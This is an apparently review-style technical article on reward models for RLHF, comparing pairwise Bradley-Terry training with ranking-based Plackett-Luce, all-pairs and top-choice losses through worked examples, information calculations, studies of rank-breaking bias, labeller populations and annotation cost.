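# Listwise versus pairwise reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback

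## Pairs, rankings and three meanings of "listwise"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where people can recognise a good answer but would struggle to write a rule for one, for example when judging the tone of a reply or what a summary should leave out. People judge a sample of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments. The reward model then grades the language model's answers during further training.

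Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to a prompt, where a labeller has picked the better one. Labellers can also rank a larger set of answers, such as four or seven, from best to worst. We don't yet know whether training on rankings would produce reward models that generalise better, and through them better language models. The question is hard to settle partly because "listwise", the usual name for this alternative, covers three separate changes to the method.

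### How RLHF works

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method as three steps applied to a language model that can already follow instructions.

Developers first collect preferences. They sample two or more responses to each prompt, from one model or several, and labellers compare them.

They then fit the reward model, which is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score. The model takes the prompt and one response as input and scores that response. Training adjusts the model until the responses labellers preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

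The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, now called the "policy", generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Two algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction of a separately learned value function and less likely if it falls short. It also clips each update to limit how far the policy moves in one step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation.

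Both normally run under a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen copy of the model it started from, and training subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without the penalty, training can keep raising the score while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

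### From a pair to a ranking

Everything that separates pairs from rankings mathematically lies in the second step, where developers need a rule that connects scores to judgments. For pairs the rule is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

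Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's choice, so the loss on one pair is −log σ(s_A − s_B) when the labeller preferred A.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a ranking. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, describe it as choosing the best remaining item again and again: the labeller picks the best of all K responses, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and goes on until one is left. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the score. If s_1 is the score of the response that the labeller put first and s_K the score of the one she put last, the probability of the whole ranking is

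P(ranking) = the product, for k = 1 to K−1, of exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_(k+1)) + … + exp(s_K))

and the Plackett-Luce loss is its negative logarithm:

L(Plackett-Luce) = the sum, for k = 1 to K−1, of log(exp(s_k) + … + exp(s_K)) − s_k

A developer who has rankings need not use this loss. The all-pairs loss splits the ranking into the K(K−1)/2 pairs that it implies and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each:

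L(all-pairs) = the sum, over all i < j, of −log σ(s_i − s_j)

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write out both losses and describe the all-pairs version as replacing the true probability of a ranking with a product of marginals. For example, four responses make six pairs, and six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle (such as A over B, B over C, C over A), which can't occur when someone ranks the four responses in order. The all-pairs loss still assigns them some probability because it treats the six comparisons from one ranking as separate judgments.

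The top-choice loss goes the other way and keeps only the winner:

L(top-choice) = log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)) − s_1

This top-choice loss on all K responses is the first term of the Plackett-Luce sum. The other terms are the same loss on the K−1 responses left after removing the top one, and so on down to the last two.

With two responses, the three losses are identical. The Plackett-Luce sum has one term, log(exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)) − s_1, which is also the top-choice loss and equals −log σ(s_1 − s_2). The all-pairs sum has one pair and gives the same expression. A study that collects only pairs therefore cannot compare these losses.

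They come apart from K = 3 upwards. Take a list of four responses to which the reward model gives the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and suppose that the labeller ranked them in that order. Under Plackett-Luce there are three picks to account for:

- the response with score 2, out of all four: probability 0.644, loss 0.440
- the response with score 1, out of the remaining three: probability 0.665, loss 0.408
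- the response with score 0, out of the last two: probability 0.731, loss 0.313

The total is 1.161. The all-pairs loss has six terms. Three pairs are one point apart and contribute 0.313 each, two are two points apart and contribute 0.127 each, and one is three points apart and contributes 0.049. These sum to 1.242, or 0.207 per pair. The top-choice loss is 0.440.

How a loss changes when the reward model's ranking differs from the labeller's matters more than the loss's size. In the table, the four scores stay the same while the labeller's order changes. For comparison, the last row gives the losses of a model that has learned nothing and scores every response the same.

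| Scores, in the labeller's order | Plackett-Luce | All-pairs (per pair) | Top-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 (full agreement) | 1.161 | 1.242 (0.207) | 0.440 |
| 2, 1, −1, 0 (last two exchanged) | 2.161 | 2.242 (0.374) | 0.440 |
| 1, 2, 0, −1 (first two exchanged) | 1.923 | 2.242 (0.374) | 1.440 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (no information) | 3.178 | 4.159 (0.693) | 1.386 |

An exchange at the bottom of the list does not change the top-choice loss. The all-pairs loss rises by the same amount whether the exchange is at the top or the bottom, because either one reverses exactly one pair with a one-point gap. The Plackett-Luce loss rises by 1.00 for the exchange at the bottom but by only 0.76 for the one at the top. Once the response with score 1 has come first, the response with score 2 is easy to predict as the next pick from the remaining three. That second pick adds 0.170 to the loss, compared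 with 0.408 before the exchange. The three losses therefore train a reward model somewhat differently even on identical data. Which of them makes the best use of a ranking is a question for statistical theory.

Developers must also choose whether to sum or average the all-pairs loss within each prompt. A list of four responses yields six pairs and a list of nine yields 36, so summing lets prompts with long lists dominate the loss. Lambert gives the averaged form, in which each prompt contributes one grouped update.

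None of these losses fixes a zero point. If every score for a prompt goes up by the same constant c, each numerator and denominator is multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes this invariance for Plackett-Luce, and Lambert notes it for Bradley-Terry. Listwise reward models therefore don't learn an absolute reward scale, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as an advantage over pairwise models, which it says learn only differences. The training signal for a Plackett-Luce reward model, like that for a Bradley-Terry model, doesn't distinguish a prompt with four good answers from a prompt with four bad ones. Nor does a ranking record how much better the first response is than the third, as the same book claims. A labeller who finds the best response barely better than the next gives the same ranking as one who finds it vastly better.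 Any gaps a reward model learns come from how consistently responses of one sort beat responses of another across many judgments, and pairs carry that information too.

### Three things called listwise

The word can refer to what the labeller does, to how the loss works, or to what the reward model reads.

**Ranked data.** The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses "listwise" for comparisons in which people rank several candidates. It notes that a developer can fit the rankings with Plackett-Luce or break them into pairs, so "listwise" in this sense doesn't specify the loss. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, is the best-known example of breaking rankings into pairs.

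"Listwise" can describe a **loss on the whole ranking**, where the reward model is trained on the probability of the complete order. Katkuri and colleagues tested the effect of changing this loss while collecting the data in the same way. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, ranked three, four or five camera frames from a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers fitted the reward model either with the Plackett-Luce loss on each full ranking or with the Bradley-Terry loss on the three, six or ten pairs it implied. The number of queries, the ranking size and the way of sampling frames were the same, so the two conditions differ by design only in the loss. Their other baselines query the vision-language model about two frames at a time, so comparisons with those change the data as well.

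**Joint scoring.** An ordinary reward model reads the prompt with one response at a time, whatever loss it was trained with. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one that reads all the candidates together. They join the prompt and N responses into a single sequence, with separators, and run the model once. Each response's score is computed from the model's internal state at that response's last token. Each response can draw only on the ones before it, and the researchers shuffle the order during training to keep the model from favouring a position. They call the design multi-response rather than listwise, but people may have this design in mind when they say that a reward model looks at the whole list.

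A system can have any one of the three without the other two:

| Set-up | Ranked data | Loss on the whole ranking | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry loss, one response read at a time | no | no | no |
| Rankings, all-pairs loss, one response read at a time | **yes** | no | no |
| Pair judgments merged into an order, Plackett-Luce loss, one response read at a time | no | **yes** | no |
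| Pairs, Bradley-Terry loss, both responses read together | no | no | **yes** |
| Rankings, Plackett-Luce loss, all responses read together | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

The merging step in the third row has been used in practice. For a video benchmark, Yang and colleagues took about 94,000 pair judgments on the answers of 19 models, removed circular preferences, and sorted the rest into one order per question. They used these orders for testing, but a developer could also train on them with a Plackett-Luce loss, even though no labeller ranked a list. The fourth row describes most of their own reward model's training data. Only 35.1% of the samples contain more than two responses, and on all the others the model's loss is exactly Bradley-Terry.

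For the longer lists, that model uses the top-choice loss, which doesn't fit neatly into any one column. Like Plackett-Luce, it uses the scores of all the responses at once, but it ignores the order below first place, so a labeller would only need to name the best response.

Joint scoring also differs from the other two in the reward model it produces. A model that reads one response at a time gives a fixed score for a given prompt and response, so a developer can use it in PPO or GRPO however it was trained. A joint scorer's score for a response can depend on the other responses scored with it. GRPO already samples a group of responses for each prompt, which a joint scorer can read together, but some set-ups sample only one. The results of Zhu and colleagues, like the formulas above, assume a score that depends only on the prompt and the response, so those results do not carry over to joint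 scorers without further argument.

Studies often change two of these things at once. Yang and colleagues compare their design with a conventional reward model that reads responses separately and trains with the pairwise loss, so an advantage for the new model could come from either difference or from both.

### Three levels of generalising better

"Better" needs the same care, because a reward model can generalise to more data of the same kind, to new material, or to responses that the policy produces because the reward model scores them highly. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. At every level, the clean comparison changes one of the three things in the table and keeps the other two fixed, along with the base model and the amount of labelling effort.

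The mildest test uses judgments that researchers set aside from the collection they trained on. The labellers, the kind of prompt and the models that wrote the responses are all the same. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen judgments that the reward model's scores reproduce. Set-aside rankings complicate this slightly, because one can count the implied pairs that come out right or count how often the top-scoring response is the labeller's favourite. Guessing gets 50% on the first count and, with four responses, 25% on the second, so the two kinds of figure do not belong in one column. The second also plays to the strengths of a top-choice loss, which trains for that and nothing else. The question at this level is: *does the change raise the share of unseen judgments that the reward model reproduces, when those judgments come from the same labellers, prompts and response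 sources as the training data?*

New prompts and new response sources make a harder test. A reward model may have learned that labellers liked the longer of two answers from a particular pair of models, which is a good predictor inside the collection and a poor one outside it. Benchmarks test for this with material from elsewhere. In the image benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, for instance, people ranked the answers of eight models ranging from GPT-5 to the much smaller LLaVA-7B. Rankings could plausibly help here, since one list can show a labeller's taste across several sources at once. But that would be an effect of which responses the developer put in the list, and a developer can draw pairs from the same eight models. The question becomes: *does the change raise accuracy on prompts and response sources that were absent from training, with the same variety of responses available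 to both reward models during training?*

The last level concerns the new responses that a policy produces while an algorithm is optimising it. The policy drifts towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Zhu and colleagues give a small mathematical example in which an accurate reward estimate still leads to a poor policy. With four possible responses, the standard estimate of the reward converges on the truth, measured over the comparisons in the data. Yet a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the labellers make. A pessimistic version of the estimate, which marks down responses that the data hardly cover, closes the gap as the data grow. The example uses pairs, but they note that it also holds for rankings, because a pair is a ranking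 of two responses.

How new the policy's responses are to the reward model depends on the set-up. In their robot experiments, Katkuri and colleagues alternate between training the reward model and the policy. The policy acts, a vision-language model ranks frames from a growing store of the policy's behaviour, the reward model learns from the rankings, and the policy trains again. The next round of rankings can then expose mistakes in the reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. A reward model frozen during reinforcement learning is not corrected in this way.

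One can only test this level by training policies, and that brings in noise of its own. Yu and colleagues warn that a policy's performance also reflects the optimisation algorithm and the randomness of the environment, so it is an imperfect measure of the reward model. For simulated tasks the researcher can at least check success directly. For open-ended text, "true quality" has to mean the verdict of people, or of some other judge that had no part in training the reward model. With that understood, the question is: *at the same KL divergence from the starting model, does a policy trained against the changed reward model produce responses of higher true quality, and can training go further before that quality starts to fall?*

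## What statistical theory says a ranking is worth

A labeller who ranks four responses orders six pairs, but she gives less information than she would in six separate comparisons, because once she has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. The value of a ranking can fairly be measured by the number of independent comparisons, each between two freshly sampled responses, that would be needed to estimate the reward model equally well.

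### Counting a ranking in pairs

The calculation is short if scores are linear, meaning that the reward model multiplies each fixed feature of the response by a weight from a list, θ, and adds up the products. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption. Their features are what a language model computes before its last layer, and training adjusts only θ. Some reward models in use are this simple. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, fits a linear Plackett-Luce reward to rankings, using a "rubric embedding" of each response as its features.

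Fisher information measures how much data reveal about θ. It is large when a small change in θ would make the observed judgments noticeably less likely. If each judgment provides twice as much information, half as many judgments are needed for the same precision. Suppose that the K responses are equally good, so every order is equally likely, and that their features are independent draws with covariance Σ.

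For one pair, each choice has probability 1/2, so the information is a quarter of the covariance of the feature difference. The difference between two independent draws has covariance 2Σ, so a pair provides information Σ/2, which is the unit used here.

Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of picks. A pick from m equally good responses carries information equal to the spread of their features around their own mean, which averages (1 − 1/m)Σ. Adding up the picks, from K responses down to two, gives

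(1 − 1/K) + … + (1 − 1/2) = K − H_K, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

times Σ. In units of Σ/2, a ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) pairs. The top-choice loss uses only the first pick and gets 2(1 − 1/K).

The all-pairs loss needs one more step because its pairs share responses, so their errors are correlated. If the K(K−1)/2 pairs were independent, their total information would be K(K−1)/4 times Σ. But the response in place k wins K−k pairs and loses k−1, so its features enter the gradient of the loss with weight (K+1−2k)/2. The squares of these weights sum to K(K²−1)/12, so the gradient's actual variance is K(K²−1)/12 times Σ. The effective information is the square of K(K−1)/4 divided by K(K²−1)/12, again in units of Σ. Since one independent pair contributes Σ/2, this is equivalent to 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) independent pairs.

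With four responses, for example, the weights are 3/2, 1/2, −1/2 and −3/2, and their squares sum to 5. Six independent pairs would give a sum of 3. The effective information is therefore 3²/5 = 9/5, the same as from 3.6 independent pairs.

The table is an original calculation from these formulas, not a published result.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Plackett-Luce loss | All-pairs loss | Top-choice loss | All-pairs as a share of Plackett-Luce |
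|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 | 94% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.81 | 7.88 | 1.71 | 89% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 | 88% |

Most of the gain comes from the ranked data rather than the loss. A developer who replaces each pair with a ranking of four responses and keeps the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to all pairs in the ranking, gets 3.6 times as much information per label. Switching to the Plackett-Luce loss adds another 6%, about as much as labelling 65 more rankings for every thousand. This advantage grows slowly with the length of the list, but the all-pairs loss always keeps at least three quarters of the information that Plackett-Luce extracts. Recording only the best response loses far more, because that label provides less information than two pairs, however long the list is.

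Real responses are not equally good, but the pattern is similar when their quality differs. Suppose responses A, B and C have exponentiated scores of 4, 2 and 1, and a single number θ scales the gaps between their scores. For estimating θ, a ranking is worth 2.41 random pairs from the same three under Plackett-Luce, 2.30 under all-pairs and 1.47 under top-choice. The figures for equally good responses were 2.33, 2.25 and 1.33.

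This count leaves out information about how responses in different comparisons relate. If a labeller compares A with B and C with D, her answers don't connect A to C unless the responses share features, whereas a ranking of all four relates A to C directly. This matters less for a neural reward model, which shares features across all its inputs, than for a method that estimates each response's score separately.

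### What the theorems prove

Zhu and colleagues prove the ordering of the two full-ranking losses in general, without assuming equal quality. If labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model, both estimates converge on the true θ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n rankings. The Plackett-Luce estimate has the smaller variance once n is large, because it maximises the true likelihood and the all-pairs estimate maximises a substitute. (Anyone who computes with their variance formula should halve the Plackett-Luce information, since the sum counts each pair of responses in both orders. At K = 2 the two losses are the same, but the printed formula gives one estimate half the variance of the other.)

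Their simulations agree with the theory. They drew three-dimensional features and weights from a Gaussian distribution, generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and fitted both losses. Both errors fell as the data grew, but the Plackett-Luce error was smaller, by a larger margin with nine responses than with four.

A better estimate of θ need not give a better policy. The same paper gives an example in which a greedy policy stays at least 0.1 short of the best one. The theorem does not rule this out, because it weights error in each direction of feature space by how well the comparisons cover that direction. An estimate can therefore count as accurate while being badly wrong about responses that labellers rarely saw, and a greedy policy tends to pick those responses. Zhu and colleagues ran this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, a hundred times at each size. The reward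 error shrank as comparisons were added, but the greedy policy did not become good.

As a remedy, they build a confidence region around the estimate and rate each policy by the worst θ in the region. The guarantee for this pessimistic policy has two factors, √(d/n) and a measure of how well the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. Rankings help with the first because each one carries more information than a single pairwise comparison. The second depends on which responses the developer shows to labellers, so ranking four near-identical answers does not improve it. For neural networks, where the exact method is impractical, they regard the penalty that keeps InstructGPT's policy close to its starting model as a form of the same pessimism.

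For some time, several published error bounds got worse as the list length K increased. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the Plackett-Luce error grows with K², while their bound for all-pairs does not depend on K. Their own variance result implies the reverse, and they attribute the discrepancy to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, found the same pattern in two later analyses, whose bounds grow with K³. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so a bound that rises with K is not evidence that rankings make the estimate less accurate.

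Lee and colleagues prove a bound that falls with K. They study an online setting. In each of T rounds a prompt arrives, the algorithm picks up to K responses for the labeller to rank, and θ is updated. The algorithm, M-AUPO, builds the list greedily so that the average uncertainty about its members is as high as possible. If every list has K responses, the final policy's average shortfall from the best achievable reward is at most of the order of

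d / √(K × T)

ignoring logarithmic factors and a second term that fades faster as T grows. That second term grows with K⁴ for the Plackett-Luce loss and does not grow with K for all-pairs, so the guarantee for long lists takes hold sooner with all-pairs.

They also show that no method can beat d/(K√T), which is a factor of √K below their upper bound. The true rate is probably close to the upper bound. A ranking consists of K−1 picks, each carrying limited information, so the total information in a ranking can't grow much faster than K.

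The bound depends on K and T only through their product, K × T, which is the number of responses that labellers read. By this measure, a thousand lists of eight are worth four thousand pairs, since both require reading eight thousand responses. The table above favours rankings more because it keeps the constants that such bounds drop. It shows that a ranking of four is worth 0.96 of a pair per response read, compared with 0.5 for a single pair. These figures don't account for any extra effort per response that ranking may take.

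In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the all-pairs version of M-AUPO did better than the Plackett-Luce version, which appears to contradict Zhu and colleagues. The synthetic test had five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses. After 200 rounds with lists of five, the average shortfall over 20 runs was 0.02 with all-pairs and 0.04 with Plackett-Luce. Lee and colleagues attribute this to approximation error. To choose which responses to show, the Plackett-Luce version has to average over possible rankings, which they estimated from five random samples, while the all-pairs version can compute its choice exactly.

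So the two versions ranked different lists, and the result is weak evidence about which loss extracts more information from the same ranking. The difference is also small compared with the noise. One baseline always shows two responses, which makes the losses identical, yet its two results still differ by 0.01 (0.14 against 0.13). The practical case for all-pairs is better supported, because with lists of ten it took 1.3 seconds to run the 200 rounds, while Plackett-Luce took 6.9.

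Lee and colleagues also tested M-AUPO on two collections of real questions and answers, TREC-DL and NECTAR, but reported results only for the all-pairs version. Longer lists again gave better policies. A reward model replaced human labellers and generated rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, so these tests can't show how well either loss works when human rankings don't follow Plackett-Luce.

### Splits that distort the scores

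The all-pairs loss is safe because it uses every pair. Practitioners sometimes keep only some pairs, such as the best response against the worst, because they expect that pair to have the clearest label. Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs rank-breaking, and some ways of doing it bias the scores no matter how much data there is. Rank-breaking is older than RLHF, and Lee and colleagues cite work on it by Azari Soufiani and colleagues from 2013 and by Khetan and Oh from 2016.

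Keeping only the best-against-worst pair from each ranking can overstate how strongly a labeller prefers one response to another. Suppose responses A, B and C have exponentiated scores of 4, 2 and 1. A labeller who compares only A and C prefers A with odds of 4 to 1. If she ranks all three under Plackett-Luce, the order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, and the reverse order has probability 1/7 × 1/3 = 1/21. These are the only two rankings that put A and C at opposite ends, so in the best-against-worst pairs that contain both, A beats C with odds of 8 to 1.

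| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of A over C |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.0 |
| The best response against each of the others | 4.0 |
| Neighbours in the ranking only | 2.75 |
| Each response against the worst | 5.8 |
| The best response against the worst | 8.0 |

The rule behind the table is that a developer may select pairs by the winner's place but not by the loser's. While A and C are both unranked, A is four times as likely as C to be picked next, whichever responses the labeller has already picked. Pairing each picked response with every response below it, or with one of them chosen at random, preserves those odds. Requiring the loser to be last makes the selection depend on later picks as well. Since a weak response is more likely to finish last, this makes the weaker of the two look weaker than it is.

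The error from training on best-against-worst pairs would be hard to detect with held-out pairs of the same kind. In this example, the pairs imply odds of 3.33 for A over B, 2.4 for B over C and 8 for A over C. The first two multiply to give the third, so a Bradley-Terry model would fit the pairs perfectly, but with the wrong scores. Those scores still rank the three responses correctly, so accuracy on ordinary pairs need not suffer either, but the gaps between them are too wide, and unevenly so. Reinforcement learning balances these gaps against the KL penalty, so exaggerated gaps push the policy further from the starting model than the labellers' judgments warrant.

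### Zero points and units

Rankings, like pairs, can't determine the absolute level of the scores, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the weights in θ to sum to zero so that the answer is unique. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, allow for this by adding an arbitrary constant to their class of reward functions.

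The missing constant is mostly harmless for training a policy. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response is best or how the differences between scores trade off against the KL penalty, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which cancels the constant. The missing constant does cause problems when someone compares scores across prompts.

The labellers' consistency sets the scale of the scores. Doubling every score raises the predicted probability of the likelier rankings, so the data can rule out the doubled scores. If two teams of labellers have the same preferences but one works more carefully, that team's judgments yield a reward model with wider gaps between scores.

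A fixed zero has to come from an item whose score the developer sets. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses lists of comparisons rather than responses, ordered by how strong each preference seems to be, with the labeller's response time as one possible clue. Each list ends with an artificial item whose score is 0. Since the strength of a comparison is the winner's score minus the loser's, ranking every comparison above zero trains the model to score winners above losers. It still doesn't fix the scores of the responses themselves, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the differences unchanged. The method's contribution is information about the size of those differences, which comes from the response times.

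### When labellers do not follow the model

Everything so far assumes that labellers follow the Plackett-Luce model. They won't follow it exactly, so the choice of loss affects what the reward model learns even from unlimited data.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry training on pairs finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So if no set of scores fits exactly, the result depends partly on which responses the developer chose to compare.

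Their result extends to the all-pairs loss, whose long-run value depends only on how often each response beats each other one. If people rank two responses in a list the way they would judge them as a pair, and the lists and pairs draw on the same responses, then training on rankings with the all-pairs loss leads to the same reward model as training on separate pairs, but with less noise. The Plackett-Luce loss fits whole orders and can produce different scores when labellers don't behave as the model assumes. If listwise training improves generalisation beyond what the extra information in the data explains, this misfit is one possible reason, but it could equally make generalisation worse.

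Careless lower ranks are a plausible misfit. Imagine a labeller who chooses the best of A, B and C just as Plackett-Luce describes, with scores of 4, 2 and 1 after exponentiation, and then orders the other two by a coin toss. With unlimited data the losses converge on these odds:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Top-choice loss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
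| All-pairs loss | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Plackett-Luce loss | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The top-choice loss gets everything right because it doesn't use the coin toss. Plackett-Luce does worst here, though not by much, because it assumes the second pick was made as carefully as the first. All three losses still rank the responses correctly. The example is deliberately extreme, and how closely real labellers resemble it is an empirical question. But it shows why the small efficiency advantage in the first table is not a strong reason to prefer Plackett-Luce, since a modest departure from the model could cancel that advantage.

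Near-certain preferences cause a different problem because they establish the order of two responses but give an imprecise estimate of the gap between them. Suppose that A and C each beat a very poor response B 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce then predict that A and C are evenly matched. If A's rate is really 99.9%, they predict that A beats C 91% of the time. A 0.9-point change in one rate, which would take thousands of comparisons to detect reliably, has moved the prediction for A against C by 41 points. If both rates had started at 50%, the same change would have moved the prediction by only 0.9 points.

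A ranking that includes A and C gives their order directly, and in that respect it is safer than two pairs that compare each of them with the same bad response, B. But if the list consists of one excellent answer, one passable and one dreadful, every labeller will give the same order, and the size of the gaps between the answers will still be unknown.

Wang and colleagues prove that in the limiting case, where labellers always prefer the better option however small the difference, comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. For example, a policy may be able to either hedge or make a guess that could be wrong. Labellers would always rank a correct guess above a hedged answer and a hedged answer above a wrong guess. Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how much better the correct guess is, which can't be inferred from perfectly consistent rankings. A reward model can learn the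 size of that gap only if labellers disagree or waver a little.

### Mixed populations

Disagreement is less useful when it comes from groups with different tastes and the reward model gives each response only one score. The model then learns a compromise that may suit nobody. A developer might prefer to find the groups and fit a separate reward model to each. Rankings can reveal something about the groups that single pairs can't, however many pairs are collected.

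*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the labellers rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. A second population is split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both, half the people prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. Rankings of three responses can't either, because no set of three contains both disputed pairs. Rankings of all four can, because they show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

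The general limit is adapted from a 2016 result by Zhao and colleagues. If each of k groups follows a Plackett-Luce model, rankings of 2k−1 or fewer items are not always enough to recover the groups, so two groups can require rankings of four items, and four groups rankings of eight. In a synthetic test with a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, sorting judgments into three or four groups from pairs alone was no better than guessing, but longer rankings recovered the groups.

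The limit applies to individual judgments with no record of who made them. If a developer knows that the same person answered several pairs, those answers together can show which preferences tend to occur together, much as a ranking does. Splitting a ranking into anonymous pairs loses this information.

For rankings that are too short, their method, MoPLEx, generates extra responses with the base model, places them below the ones people ranked, and fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models to the longer lists. They prove that enough extra responses make the groups recoverable. However, the proof concerns rankings in which any response could have reached the top places, whereas MoPLEx always puts the generated ones at the bottom. The method assumes that people would have ranked them there too. A check on one dataset gave this assumption some support, as a trained ranking model scored over 81%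 of the generated responses below the existing ones and put none in the top two.

The main test used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Li and colleagues kept the cases where these rankings differed and treated each criterion as a group. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, compared with about 27% for three methods based on mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. MoPLEx also ordered 75.0% of response pairs correctly, compared with 60.6% for the best of the other three.

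They then removed one component at a time. Fitting a single model instead of a mixture lowered the accuracy on response pairs from 75.0% to 65.5%, and leaving out the generated responses lowered it to 70.7%. Keeping the mixture but splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it to 71.6%. This 3.4-point drop is the study's closest test of the loss alone, but it could be partly chance, because each condition had three runs and the standard deviations were almost 3 points.

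## What rankings cost to collect and how reliable they are

Developers pay labellers for their time, so whether a ranking is better value than pairs depends on how long it takes. By the previous section's count, a ranking of four responses provides as much information as 3.83 pairs, so it is better value only if it takes less than 3.83 times as long as one pair. Suppose a pair takes three minutes. A labeller who ranks four responses in eight minutes provides more information per hour than she would by judging pairs. If the ranking takes her fifteen minutes, she would have provided more information by judging five pairs in that time.

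### Reading and comparing

Annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions, took about 180 seconds on average to choose between two responses, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds, so three minutes is a realistic estimate for a pair. A guess at how that time divides up is 40 seconds on the prompt, 50 on each response and 40 on the decision.

Ranking a list takes less reading per response than comparing a pair, because the labeller reads the prompt once for the whole list. Reading for four responses takes at most twice as long as reading for two, and less than that if the prompt is long. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives this saving as the reason why human preference data often come as ranked lists, and cites InstructGPT and OpenAssistant, an open collection of assistant conversations.

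Comparing favours pairs. Sorting four responses two at a time can take five comparisons, but the finished ranking is worth only 3.83 independent pairs. Seven responses can take 13 comparisons for a ranking worth 8.81 pairs, and nine can take 19 for one worth 12.34. A labeller who sorts in this way gains nothing on the comparisons themselves, so the ranking has to win through the reading it saves. How much it saves depends on whether she can keep the responses in mind:

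| How the labeller ranks four responses | Time | Relative to one pair | Value per three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each response once, then makes five comparisons from memory | 440 s | 2.4 times | 1.57 pairs |
| Rereads both responses for every comparison | 740 s | 4.1 times | 0.93 pairs |

These are worked examples, not measurements. The first row is plausible for short responses and the second for long ones, where the labeller has forgotten the details of the first response by the time she reaches the fourth. She might instead form an overall impression of each response and rank them by that, which would be quicker than the method in either row.

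### What people's timings show

Yu and colleagues describe rankings as a greater burden on annotators, but they give no timings. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Its 360 participants gave repeated feedback to a system that adjusted either news summaries or the colours of photos to their taste. Each participant used one of six interfaces, with 30 people per interface in each task. With one interface, participants chose between two options, and with another they ranked a longer list, with ties allowed.

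In the summary task, people spent longer on each list than on each pair, but about the same time per summary. The data were roughly fourteen times as likely if time per summary did not differ than if it did. At that rate, a ranking of four would take twice as long as a pair and be worth nearly four pairs. The photo results are unclear because the difference in time per photo is not significant in the paper's text but is significant in its table of statistics.

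Two features of the experiment limit its usefulness to developers. Participants worked on the same article for up to 20 rounds, so even those who judged pairs did not have to read a new article each time. In RLHF, a new pair often comes with a new prompt, which would make rankings compare more favorably with pairs than they did here. But the summaries were short, and several responses should be harder to remember when they are longer.

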